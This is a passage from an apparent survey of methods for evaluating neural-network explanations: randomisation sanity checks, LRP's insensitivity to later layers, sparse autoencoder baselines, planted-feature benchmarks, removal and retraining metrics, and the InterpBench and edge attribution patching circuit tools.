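In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two such tests for saliency maps, which show attributions as heat maps over an image. In the first test, they randomised a network's weights layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and recomputed the map after each step until no learned weights remained. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. The networks they tested included Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photos.

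The second test trains networks on data with randomised labels. These networks memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on their training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces the same maps for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, the maps explain nothing about how images relate to labels.

The results differed by method:

- Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. So did GradCAM, which highlights regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer.
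- Guided Backpropagation, which resembles the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back, barely changed when the weights were randomised. On an X-ray network that estimates children's ages from their bones, its maps for trained and random weights were virtually indistinguishable.
- Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. A bird's outline remained visible in the maps after several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the scores changed. The rank correlation between the original and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, yet it stayed high if the signs were ignored.

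The mixed result arises because both methods multiply by the input. In a linear model with a black baseline, for example, Integrated Gradients gives each pixel its weight times its brightness, so pixels with brightness 0, 0.1 and 1 get 0, 0.1 and 1 times their weights.

| Weights | Gradient map | Integrated Gradients map |
|---|---|---|
| Trained: 2, −3, 1 | 2, −3, 1 | 0, −0.3, 1 |
| Random: −1, 2, −2 | −1, 2, −2 | 0, 0.2, −2 |

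Integrated Gradients ranks the pixels in the same order for both models if signs are ignored, and in exactly the reverse order if they are kept. In a real image, a black pixel gets a score of zero whatever the weights are, and bright pixels tend to get large positive or negative scores, so the map resembles the image.

A black pixel correctly scores zero, since it contributed nothing to the difference in output for either model. But a recognisable bird in the map isn't evidence that the network learned to recognise birds. Viewers can mistake it for evidence even when the method satisfies completeness, because software usually rescales a map before displaying it, which hides the total.

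Adebayo and colleagues also found that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. An edge detector used as an attribution method would trivially satisfy implementation invariance, since it gives the same map for every network, but it would completely fail both randomisation tests.

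A method can satisfy five of the six attribution axioms and still fail these tests. Suppose we divide the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the pixels in proportion to their brightness, using a black baseline. This rule satisfies completeness, sensitivity(a), implementation invariance, linearity and symmetry, and violates only dummy. But after rescaling, the map is either the image or its negative, whatever the network has learned.

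### Why some relevance methods ignore later layers

Some popular methods have a defect similar to that of the brightness rule, which nobody uses. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested methods that replace the gradient with their own rules for passing scores backwards through a network. These methods included several versions of LRP, which divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it.

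One of these versions counts only positive contributions. If a unit receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2, it sends three quarters of its relevance to the first source, one quarter to the second and none to the third. The shares always sum to 1, so the rule conserves relevance at every layer if constant terms also count as sources. Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation also use this rule.

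To see what goes wrong, suppose every layer has two units. The first unit sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30% to the second. The second unit sends 40% and 60% to the same two units. The first output unit stands for "cat" and the second for "dog". The table shows each unit's share as relevance moves back through the layers.

| Layers passed | Explaining "cat" | Explaining "dog" |
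|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

The total is 1 in every row, yet after five layers the explanations for "cat" and "dog" are almost identical.

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this. Each layer's shares form a matrix with no negative entries, and passing relevance through several layers multiplies their matrices. After each multiplication, the product's columns are non-negative mixtures of the previous columns, so they lie within the cone that the previous columns span. This cone narrows with each multiplication. In the limit the product has rank 1, so it turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. The theorem requires that the matrices approach a limit with no zero column and no two perpendicular columns.

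Real networks have finitely many layers, so the theorem describes a tendency in them. In a simulation with non-negative matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, an image classifier, the columns of the product became identical up to rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers can slow this convergence because each unit connects to only a small part of the layer below.

Conservation requires every column to sum to 1, so the limiting matrix has identical columns. The input scores are then a fixed pattern multiplied by f(x), and the later layers affect them only through f(x). The method satisfies its conservation property exactly, yet it gives the same heat map for every class, apart from scale and sign.

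The experiments on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another image classifier, agreed with the theory. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for an image's correct class with maps for a random class, using a standard similarity measure on which identical images score 1. Maps from the affected methods scored very close to 1, while maps from the others scored between about 0.4 and 0.8. The affected methods' maps also stayed similar when Sixt and colleagues randomised the later layers.

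Some methods that conserve relevance pass. The version of LRP that uses positive and negative contributions together does, and in networks with only linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling it is equivalent to gradient times input. DeepLIFT, whose scores sum to the difference in output from a reference input, also passes, because its rule lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT's maps became insensitive to later layers as well. Plain gradients pass even though they don't satisfy completeness. Completeness is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for passing.

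Sixt and colleagues suggest three reasons why few people had noticed the problem. First, most test images contain a single object, so a map that highlights the object looks right for any class. Second, when an explanation looks unreasonable, people can easily blame the network, an inference the axioms were supposed to justify. Third, the problem may not matter much in some applications, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local low-level features are enough to predict the illness.

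They also found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept Guided Backpropagation's maps identical when early layers were randomised. The claim that the method doesn't respond to any of the weights was therefore too strong. In their own experiments, though, randomising the last layer still didn't change the method's map.

### Objections and revised tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of weight randomisation depends on the data. If every image has one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the object, and accurate maps of the two will look alike. The paper proposes using images with more than one object, and training one network to identify a digit and another to identify a shape in the same images. A good map should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second,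 and both maps should differ from a random network's.

Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed this revised test, so such checks give no reason to prefer one over the other, according to the paper. This is a fair objection to ranking methods by the original test, but it doesn't overturn the finding about later layers. The two trained networks can differ in every layer, so their maps may differ because of the early layers alone.

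Randomising only the top of a network is also a problem, because similar maps are then not always a sign of failure. Suppose an image activates one unit in the second-to-last layer, a bird detector, while the other units stay at zero all the way from the baseline to the input. The output depends on the pixels that activate the bird detector, whatever non-zero weight the last layer gives it. A correct attribution would therefore keep the same pattern after randomisation and change only in scale or sign.

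Sixt and colleagues avoided this problem with a measure that doesn't change the network's weights. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors, passed both back to the input and measured the angle between the results. If the results always point the same way, the later layers can affect only the map's scale and sign. For the affected methods, the cosine of the angle was usually at least 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. Even in a network with only six layers, the median for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999. This is better evidence than the original test because it shows that the method couldn't have transmitted the information even if the network had used it.

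### Alignment search on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested interchange intervention accuracy in the same way, by running alignment search on networks that still had their initial random weights, with reversible neural networks as the nonlinear maps. For the small network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, the most complex map scored over 80% before the network had any training, compared with about 50% for guessing.

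The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters against the algorithm that records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Nonlinear maps matched every untrained model to the algorithm perfectly, even though untrained models can't do the indirect-object task. The two smallest models never learned the task, and they matched the algorithm less well after full training than before it.

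The triviality theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task. But a random network still keeps a lot of information about its input, so a flexible map can supply the algorithm, much as the theorem's lookup table does. A simple way to expose this is to use the same sentence as base and source. The swap then changes nothing under any invertible map, so the network gives its ordinary answer, which is often wrong if the network is untrained. Randomly chosen pairs rarely match a sentence with itself.

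Linear maps were better evidence. For the largest model, an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Comparing a map's scores on the trained and untrained models therefore provides information that a single high score does not.

Sutter and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even linear maps scored above chance on random models, so researchers should report an untrained network's score alongside the trained one's. This comparison could still fail to expose a parasite feature. If training creates one direction for gender and another for a verb's number, a map that falsely connects them might work only on the trained model.

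### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have no comparable theorem about faithfulness, so people judge them by empirical measures. One is automated interpretability, in which a language model reads examples that activate a feature, describes the feature, and then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other text. A feature gets a high score if the predictions are accurate.

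In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of them. One version kept the average and spread of each trained weight matrix but replaced the individual numbers. In many settings, the trained and random models had similar interpretability scores, although the gap was wider for the smallest models. As a control, they gave a trained model a fresh random vector for every word, so no word had a consistent representation. The control scored close to chance, which shows that the measure can detect a complete loss of structure.

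The features of the random models may not be false. A random transformer still passes on information about which word it received, so "active on the word Tuesday" could be an accurate description of one of its features. But we would learn nothing from that description about what training had added. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the models when they measured how widely a feature's activity was spread over different words. Features became less tied to single words in later layers of the trained models, but not of the random ones.

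Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the activations. In two baselines, they froze either the encoder's or the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at least 0.8.

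The table shows results for one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Probing measures how well a single feature identifies a concept such as a text's sentiment. Causal editing measures whether changing features can, for example, make the model say Paris is in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

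| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen autoencoder scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders and that current measures can't be used to confirm that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

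The second conclusion is stronger than the first. No single baseline comes close to the trained autoencoders on every measure, and the fully frozen versions are clearly worse at reconstruction and causal editing. Across several models and layers, the trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature. A decoder direction that starts there can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point. Training can therefore move it substantially toward the feature, although it can't match the feature closely.

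A synthetic experiment gives clearer evidence because the correct features were known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9% of them and the others recovered almost none, although the others still reproduced about 67% of the variation. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of the features it finds are wrong.

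### What passing a randomisation test shows

The table compares the properties of each method with its results.

| Method | Property | Result on randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | All six attribution axioms | Signed scores change, but unsigned maps look similar |
| Plain gradient | Implementation invariance, not completeness | Passes |
| GradCAM | Neither of these | Passes |
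| DeepLIFT | Completeness | Passes |
| LRP, all contributions | Relevance conservation | Passes |
| LRP, positive contributions only | Relevance conservation | Fails |
| Guided Backpropagation | Neither completeness nor implementation invariance | Fails the original test, passes the revised one |
| Edge detector | Implementation invariance | Fails |
| Alignment search, nonlinear maps | Causal consistency on tested swaps | Fails, with perfect scores on untrained language models |
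| Alignment search, linear maps | Causal consistency on tested swaps | Scores rise with training |
| Sparse autoencoders | No comparable theorem | Interpretability scores are often similar for trained and random models |

Passing a randomisation test suggests that an explanation depends on the network's weights, but it doesn't show that the explanation describes them correctly. If we reverse the sign of every score in a gradient map, the reversed map responds to randomisation exactly as the original does, but it gives the wrong direction for every effect. A program that outputs fresh noise each time would also pass, since its maps always change.

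An explanation's dependence on a network's weights can be too coarse to be useful. Sixt and colleagues tested a compromise that uses ordinary LRP in the final layers and gives positive contributions more weight in the convolutional layers. Randomising the later layers of VGG-16 changed the maps, but mostly by making whole regions stronger or weaker. The later layers could affect which part of the image stood out, but not which details stood out within it.

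## Attribution tested against planted features

To check whether an attribution is right, which randomisation tests can't do, researchers need a model whose decisive features they already know. They can get one by altering the training data so that only certain features predict the label, and confirming that the trained model uses those features. They can then test whether an attribution method finds them.

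### Making a model depend on a planted feature

Adding an obvious clue to the data isn't enough to test an attribution method, because the model may not use the clue. Suppose a cancer centre stamps the time on its X-rays, while a general hospital with fewer cancer patients doesn't. A model could rely on the timestamp, or recognise tumours and ignore it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) found this flaw in a 2020 benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues, where dogs and birds always appeared on different backgrounds. The benchmark treats the background as the correct attribution, but a model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the same data was accurate with the background alone, the animal alone, or both. They make a similar objection to Yang and Kim's 2019 benchmark of relative feature importance.

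Their own procedure first makes the original features less predictive of the label. With two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original features then has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger, so at r = 0.5 it does no better than chance. They then add an artefact that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every image now labelled positive. Any model that reaches 95% accuracy must be using the artefact. With 200 test images and r = 0.5, the probability of reaching 95% by luck is below 1 in 10⁴⁰.

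The correct region must also include places where an artefact could have appeared but didn't. If one class has a watermark at the top of the image and the other has one at the bottom, a model could rely only on the top and predict the second class when there is no watermark there. An attribution that highlights the empty top edge is then correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore take the union of all the places an artefact can occupy and measure the share of total absolute attribution that falls inside it.

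### Results on altered bird photos

The photos showed pairs of similar species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. Zhou and colleagues used five artefacts: a blurred periphery, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of random pixels and a watermark. They trained 100 image classifiers with r = 0.5, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For those 70, they expected nearly all the attribution to fall inside the region.

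None of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best on average, placing 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would place 40% there. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, GradCAM and LIME did worse. Completeness therefore went with a higher score here, but SHAP is the only one of the five methods that aims to satisfy it. According to an appendix to the 2021 version of *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, SHAP was run as GradientSHAP, with the whole test set as background data. GradientSHAP only approximates Shapley values.

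SHAP's success also depended on the artefact. Its score was the only one that rose steadily as a model became more accurate during training, and this happened only with the watermark. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, although people need most help with artefacts they can't easily see. All the methods tended to detect a watermark's presence better than its absence.

However, the expected score of nearly 100% is too strict. High accuracy proves that a model uses the artefact, but not that its output depends on nothing else. Suppose a model's score is 10w + b, where w is 1 with a watermark and −1 without, and b varies between −3 and 3 with the rest of the image. The sign of the score always correctly indicates whether the watermark is present. But if w and b both average zero, the rest of the image contributes 3 of the 13 points for an image with w = 1 and b = 3,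 so a correct attribution would place only 77% of the total inside the watermark region.

Ignoring signs lowers the figure further. If the region gets a score of 6 and two pixels outside it get 3 and −3, the scores still sum to 6, as completeness may require, but only half the attribution counts as correct. So some of the attribution counted as incorrect may be accurate. The differences between artefacts are harder to explain this way, since the models relied on all five.

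Zhou and colleagues ran similar tests on beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model was over 97% accurate. Some researchers read attention weights as attributions, but these words received only 8.6% of the total attention weight, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the text.

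They also tested rationale models, which select some words and classify the review from those words alone. This design guarantees that the selected words determine the prediction, but not that every selected word matters. When the articles in half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were random, the models selected some of the random ones, particularly when trained with reinforcement learning. A reader would wrongly conclude that those words had influenced the prediction.

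### Generated patches, synthetic scenes and known coefficients

Another approach is to keep the trained model fixed and search for inputs to which its response is known. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) started with an image of random noise and optimised two small patches. The first patch raised the model's score for class A. The second raised the score for class B without changing the score for A, whether or not the first patch was present. An explanation of the score for A should therefore assign no importance to the second patch.

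The table shows averages over 1,000 such images. The last column measures how much the explanations of two classes overlap in images where each of two patches drives its own class. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Aims to satisfy completeness | Attribution to the irrelevant patch | Overlap between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| DeepSHAP | Yes | 1.03 | 0.51 |
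| Plain gradient | No | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | No | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| GradCAM | No | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Extremal Perturbation | No | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Completeness was not associated with better results here. The two best methods in the table lack it, and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, did worst on the irrelevant patch. Khakzar and colleagues define the score for that patch as a share of the total attribution, so it can exceed 1 only if some attributions are negative or the calculation differed from the definition.

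These failures don't contradict the theorems. If the two patches were the only features and the noise image were the baseline, exact Shapley values would give the irrelevant patch zero. But DeepSHAP treats pixels as the features and only approximates Shapley values, and the dummy axiom applies only to features that don't affect the output for any input. Khakzar and colleagues checked the patch's effect only when it was fully present or absent, while Integrated Gradients also depends on the faded versions in between.

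Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, has a different weakness. When either of two patches was enough for a prediction, it tended to highlight only one. A user would then wrongly expect the prediction to change if that patch were removed.

Synthetic scenes give a more natural task but less control over what the model uses. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), models answer questions about objects in computer-generated images. For questions about a single object, LRP put 87% of its relevance on that object, Excitation Backpropagation 82% and Guided Backpropagation 64%. The first two methods, which are designed to conserve relevance, scored higher than the third, which isn't.

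But Excitation Backpropagation is one of the methods that Sixt and colleagues found insensitive to a network's later layers. A method can evidently locate the right object without showing how the network decided what to say about it. The correct region is also debatable, because a model may have to look at several objects to work out which one the question refers to. When all objects count as correct, the three scores rise to 96%, 90% and 72%.

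A third design uses a linear model and treats its coefficients as the correct explanation. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that this makes the correct explanation the same for every input. For the model 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂, the coefficients rank x₁ first. But at the input (1, 10) with a zero baseline, x₁ contributes 0.7 and x₂ contributes 3, so Integrated Gradients correctly ranks x₂ first, and the benchmark counts this as an error. Such a benchmark favours plain gradients over complete methods because the coefficients measure how fast the output changes with each feature, not how much each feature has contributed.

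*XAI-TRIS* (2023) also scores attributions against the data rather than the model. Its models distinguish shapes made of four blocks against a noisy background, in one linear and three non-linear tasks. In some versions, smoothing the noise makes background pixels correlate with pixels in the shape, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes. These background pixels are suppressor variables, like the noise reading that helps a model recover a sensor's signal. The benchmark counts attribution to them as a false positive, even though the attribution is functionally faithful if the model uses them.

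### When the planted feature is too easy to see

A watermark has sharp edges, so a method that highlights edges will highlight it whether or not the model relies on it. In a well-known 2019 study, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and many people took this as proof that LRP could expose a model's shortcuts. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) added the comparison missing from this argument.

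Researchers trained models to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photos. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. Models trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their probability of ranking a random dog above a random cat was 0.92 on photos with watermarks distributed as in training, but 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

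Clark and colleagues then compared attributions for the same test photos with and without the watermark. All five methods highlighted the watermark for all three groups of models, including those trained without watermarks. Whether the photo had a watermark explained over 45% of the variation in how much attribution that area received, while the version of the training data explained at most 3%. The five methods included Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and two versions of LRP, so completeness and relevance conservation did not prevent methods from highlighting the watermark regardless of how the model was trained. An edge detector produced similar maps.

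Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods respond mainly to how much a feature stands out. Part of the attribution may still be correct, because a model can react to a watermark it never saw in training. The models trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photos but 0.87 when half the photos had a watermark, so the watermark did affect their outputs. The measure also ignores the sign of the attribution. A model that has learned the shortcut should push watermarked photos towards "dog", while a model that hasn't learned it could push them in either direction. But someone using an ordinary unsigned heat map to check whether a model has learned a shortcut would see nearly the same picture in all three cases.

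This makes SHAP's good results with watermarks in the bird photos less impressive, especially since they improved with the watermark's size. Salience can't fully explain these results, though, because SHAP's score also rose as the models learned to use the watermark.

The shape of a planted feature also affects how well a method scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, made one dataset with square watermarks and another with horizontal stripes that encode the class in binary. They designed one attribution method that favours squares and another that averages scores across whole rows. Each did well on the dataset it suited and badly on the other. On unaltered photos, the method for squares did worst of the four they compared. Planted features are therefore more useful for revealing failures than for ranking methods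 for general use, since a method that misses a simple feature has failed an easy test.

### Removing features and retraining

Researchers usually test attributions on unaltered data by removing features. They delete the highest-scoring features first, recording the model's output after each step, then repeat the test starting with the lowest-scoring ones. If the attribution is good, the output should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The gap between the two output curves summarises the result.

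Zhou and colleagues point out that this test fails when features are redundant, just as patching can give misleading results when components are redundant. The test also uses only the order of the scores. In an example from Li and colleagues, the scores (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100) get the same result, although the second set makes the last feature far more important than the others.

A more general problem is that removing features creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, which is why Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms. Rawal and colleagues illustrate this problem with points that cluster around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is positive. For a point at (2, 2), small changes to x₁ never alter the output, so x₁ looks as irrelevant as x₂. Only changes large enough to cross zero show that x₁ matters, and most of these produce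 points between clusters, where there are no data.

Hooker and colleagues proposed an answer in 2019 called Remove and Retrain (ROAR). They remove the highest-scoring features from every training and test image, train a new model on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Retraining ensures that the test images resemble the ones the model was trained on. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the removed features carried important information.

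But the retrained model can use different features from the original. If x₁ and x₂ are equally informative and the original relied only on x₁, a correct attribution highlights x₁. As Zhou and colleagues note, removing x₁ then doesn't reduce the retrained model's accuracy, because it can use x₂, so the correct attribution gets a bad score. ROAR measures what information remains in the data, not what the original model used.

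The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the class. Li and colleagues removed 70% of the pixels from small photos in two ways. Both blanked out the centre, where the object usually is, but one also blanked out a small area at the edge whose position depended on the class. Retrained models reached 88% accuracy with the class-dependent area blanked out and 66% without it. An attribution method whose highlighted shapes differ by class could get a poor ROAR score for the same reason, even if it had found every important pixel.

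### Leave-one-out scores and LRP

The simplest removal score is leave-one-out, the change in output after deleting a single feature. It depends only on the model's inputs and outputs, so it satisfies implementation invariance. But it requires a separate run of the model for every feature. LRP needs only one backward pass, so You and colleagues asked whether it could approximate leave-one-out in transformers.

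They first measured this on their two small attention networks that differ only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of just 0.79 with each other. The scores' correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both networks, as its theorem guarantees, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so implementation invariance wasn't enough to produce agreement with leave-one-out.

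They then tested BERT on two sets of film reviews, SST and the longer IMDB reviews. One of the methods they compared, attention rollout, combines attention weights across layers. CP-LRP is an older version of LRP for transformers. The removal gap is the difference between the two removal curves, and a larger gap is better.

| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal gap |
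|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

The two versions of LRP differ in how they handle attention. An attention head computes a weighted average of vectors, called values, from other words. The weights come from a softmax, a function that turns matching scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. AttnLRP uses its equal-split rule for products to send half the relevance through the weights, then passes that half back through the softmax.

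You et al. suspect that the softmax rule makes two kinds of error. First, if all the matching scores are equal, the weights are equal too, and the rule can spread relevance over words that contribute nothing. Second, the rule relies on a straight-line approximation around the current scores, which can miss the large effect of removing a word.

On SST, using CP-LRP's rule only in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while using it only in layers 1 to 6 raised the correlation to 0.29. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results don't show this pattern, since using CP-LRP's rule in the first seven layers gave 0.30 and using it in the last six gave 0.26. CP-LRP also avoids both the softmax rule and the equal split between weights and values, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

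The figures for Integrated Gradients may understate its agreement with leave-one-out. You et al. divided each set of scores by its total, which for a complete method like Integrated Gradients is f(x) − f(x′). If that difference is negative, the division reverses the sign of every score.

Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. It gives redundant words, such as "dull" and "tedious" in the film review, zero each. For x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), it gives each feature 24, because setting any of them to zero removes the whole output. These scores sum to 72 rather than the output of 24, so they violate completeness. Integrated Gradients also divides the credit equally, giving each feature 8. AttnLRP divides it unequally, with scores of 6, 6 and 12, so in this example the fault is in its propagation rule.

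The table also shows that different removal-based scores can rank the same methods differently. On SST, CP-LRP is much closer to leave-one-out than AttnLRP is, but AttnLRP has the larger removal gap. On both datasets, leave-one-out has a smaller removal gap than either version of LRP. When words interact, single deletions and long sequences of deletions measure different things, much as sufficiency and comprehensiveness do.

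Rawal and colleagues found a more basic failure on four datasets about credit, income and crime. Two common removal-based scores measure how much the output changes when someone perturbs the features an explanation ranks highest, or those it ranks lowest. Random explanations scored particularly well on both. On linear models, six ways of comparing an explanation with the coefficients also gave substantially different results. A claim that one attribution method is more faithful than another therefore means little unless the score is specified.

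### Scoring explanations without a known answer

Li and colleagues tried to avoid both retraining and planted features by using two measures, soundness and completeness. Soundness is the share of the attribution that falls on features that are predictive for the model. Completeness here is the share of the predictive information that the highlighted features cover, and is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

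To estimate soundness, they start with an empty image and add pixels in batches, from the highest-scoring down, filling the gaps by interpolation. If a batch barely raises the model's accuracy, its pixels count as unpredictive. They stop at a fixed accuracy and calculate how much of the attribution so far went to predictive batches. Unlike a removal curve, this measure takes the size of the scores into account. To compare coverage, they remove every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold and see which method's removals reduce accuracy most.

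Redundancy remains a problem. Suppose three batches have attributions of 50, 40 and 10. The first raises accuracy to 60%, the second duplicates the first and adds nothing, and the third raises accuracy to 80%, where the process stops. Soundness is then 60%, even if the model uses all three batches. Li and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the predictive features, but the proof assumes that equal accuracy means equal information, which doesn't follow from their stated assumption that higher accuracy means more information.

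Rawal and colleagues proposed AXE, which tests an explanation using real data points rather than altered inputs. It finds the points closest to the input on the explanation's highest-ranked features alone, then checks whether the model's predictions for those neighbours match its prediction for the input. In the four-cluster example, the neighbours of (2, 2) on x₁ all have an output of 1, so an explanation that ranks x₁ highest scores about 1. The neighbours on x₂ are split between 0 and 1, so an explanation that ranks x₂ highest scores about 0.5.

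AXE was tested on ten models that relied on sex or race but were designed to make LIME or SHAP point to a harmless feature. It ranked the correct explanation higher for all ten. Of the two removal-based scores, one failed on three models and the other on seven, probably because both perturb inputs in much the same way as LIME and SHAP.

AXE tests whether features predict the model's output, not whether the model uses them. If x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, an explanation that names x₂ scores the same as one that names x₁, even for a model that ignores x₂. Only inputs where the two features differ could distinguish these explanations, and AXE avoids such inputs because they are unnatural.

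## Circuit discovery tested against known circuits

A circuit is a claim about the inside of a network, so researchers can check it against a known answer only if they chose the network's mechanism themselves. A planted feature is not enough, because it gives them a known answer only about the input.

### Networks built to follow a circuit

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. The network runs that program by construction, so its mechanism is already known. But compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they never store several features in the same dimensions, which trained networks seem to do. A discovery method that succeeds on a compiled network could fail on a trained one.

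Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic networks by training them to follow a given circuit. They first assigned each step of a program to particular attention heads or MLP blocks, the two main kinds of component in a transformer. During training, they swapped activations between inputs in both the network and the program, and penalised the network whenever its output differed from the program's.

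An earlier version of this training never swapped the components outside the circuit, so those components could still affect the output. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. Component A holds 3x + 2, B holds x, C holds −x, and the network outputs A + B + C. Its answers are right because B and C cancel, and swapping A changes the output as it should. But B and C each affect the output, so A isn't the whole mechanism. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they swap a component outside the circuit. They trained their main networks until both kinds of swap gave the expected output every time on validation data.

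The InterpBench collection has 86 networks, 85 that follow compiled programs and one that follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Their weights are distributed much more like those of normally trained networks than compiled weights are.

The evidence that these networks follow their circuits is itself a swap test. It is stronger than searching for an alignment map after training, because Gupta and colleagues fixed the location of each step beforehand. But the circuits are known only at the level of whole heads and blocks. Components outside a circuit can also still add a constant to the output, which matters when researchers patch with zeros.

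### Edge attribution patching

Circuit discovery methods usually search for edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. In a transformer, each component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so there are many edges (32,491 in GPT-2 small). Patching them individually takes one run per edge.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once. It works as follows:

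1. Run the network on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, and record the output of every component u as z_u and z′_u.
2. Choose a loss L that measures how badly the network does the task. On the clean prompt, compute the gradient of L with respect to the input of every component v, written ∇_v L.
3. Score the edge from u to v as (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L.
4. Build a circuit from the edges with the largest scores, usually ignoring signs.

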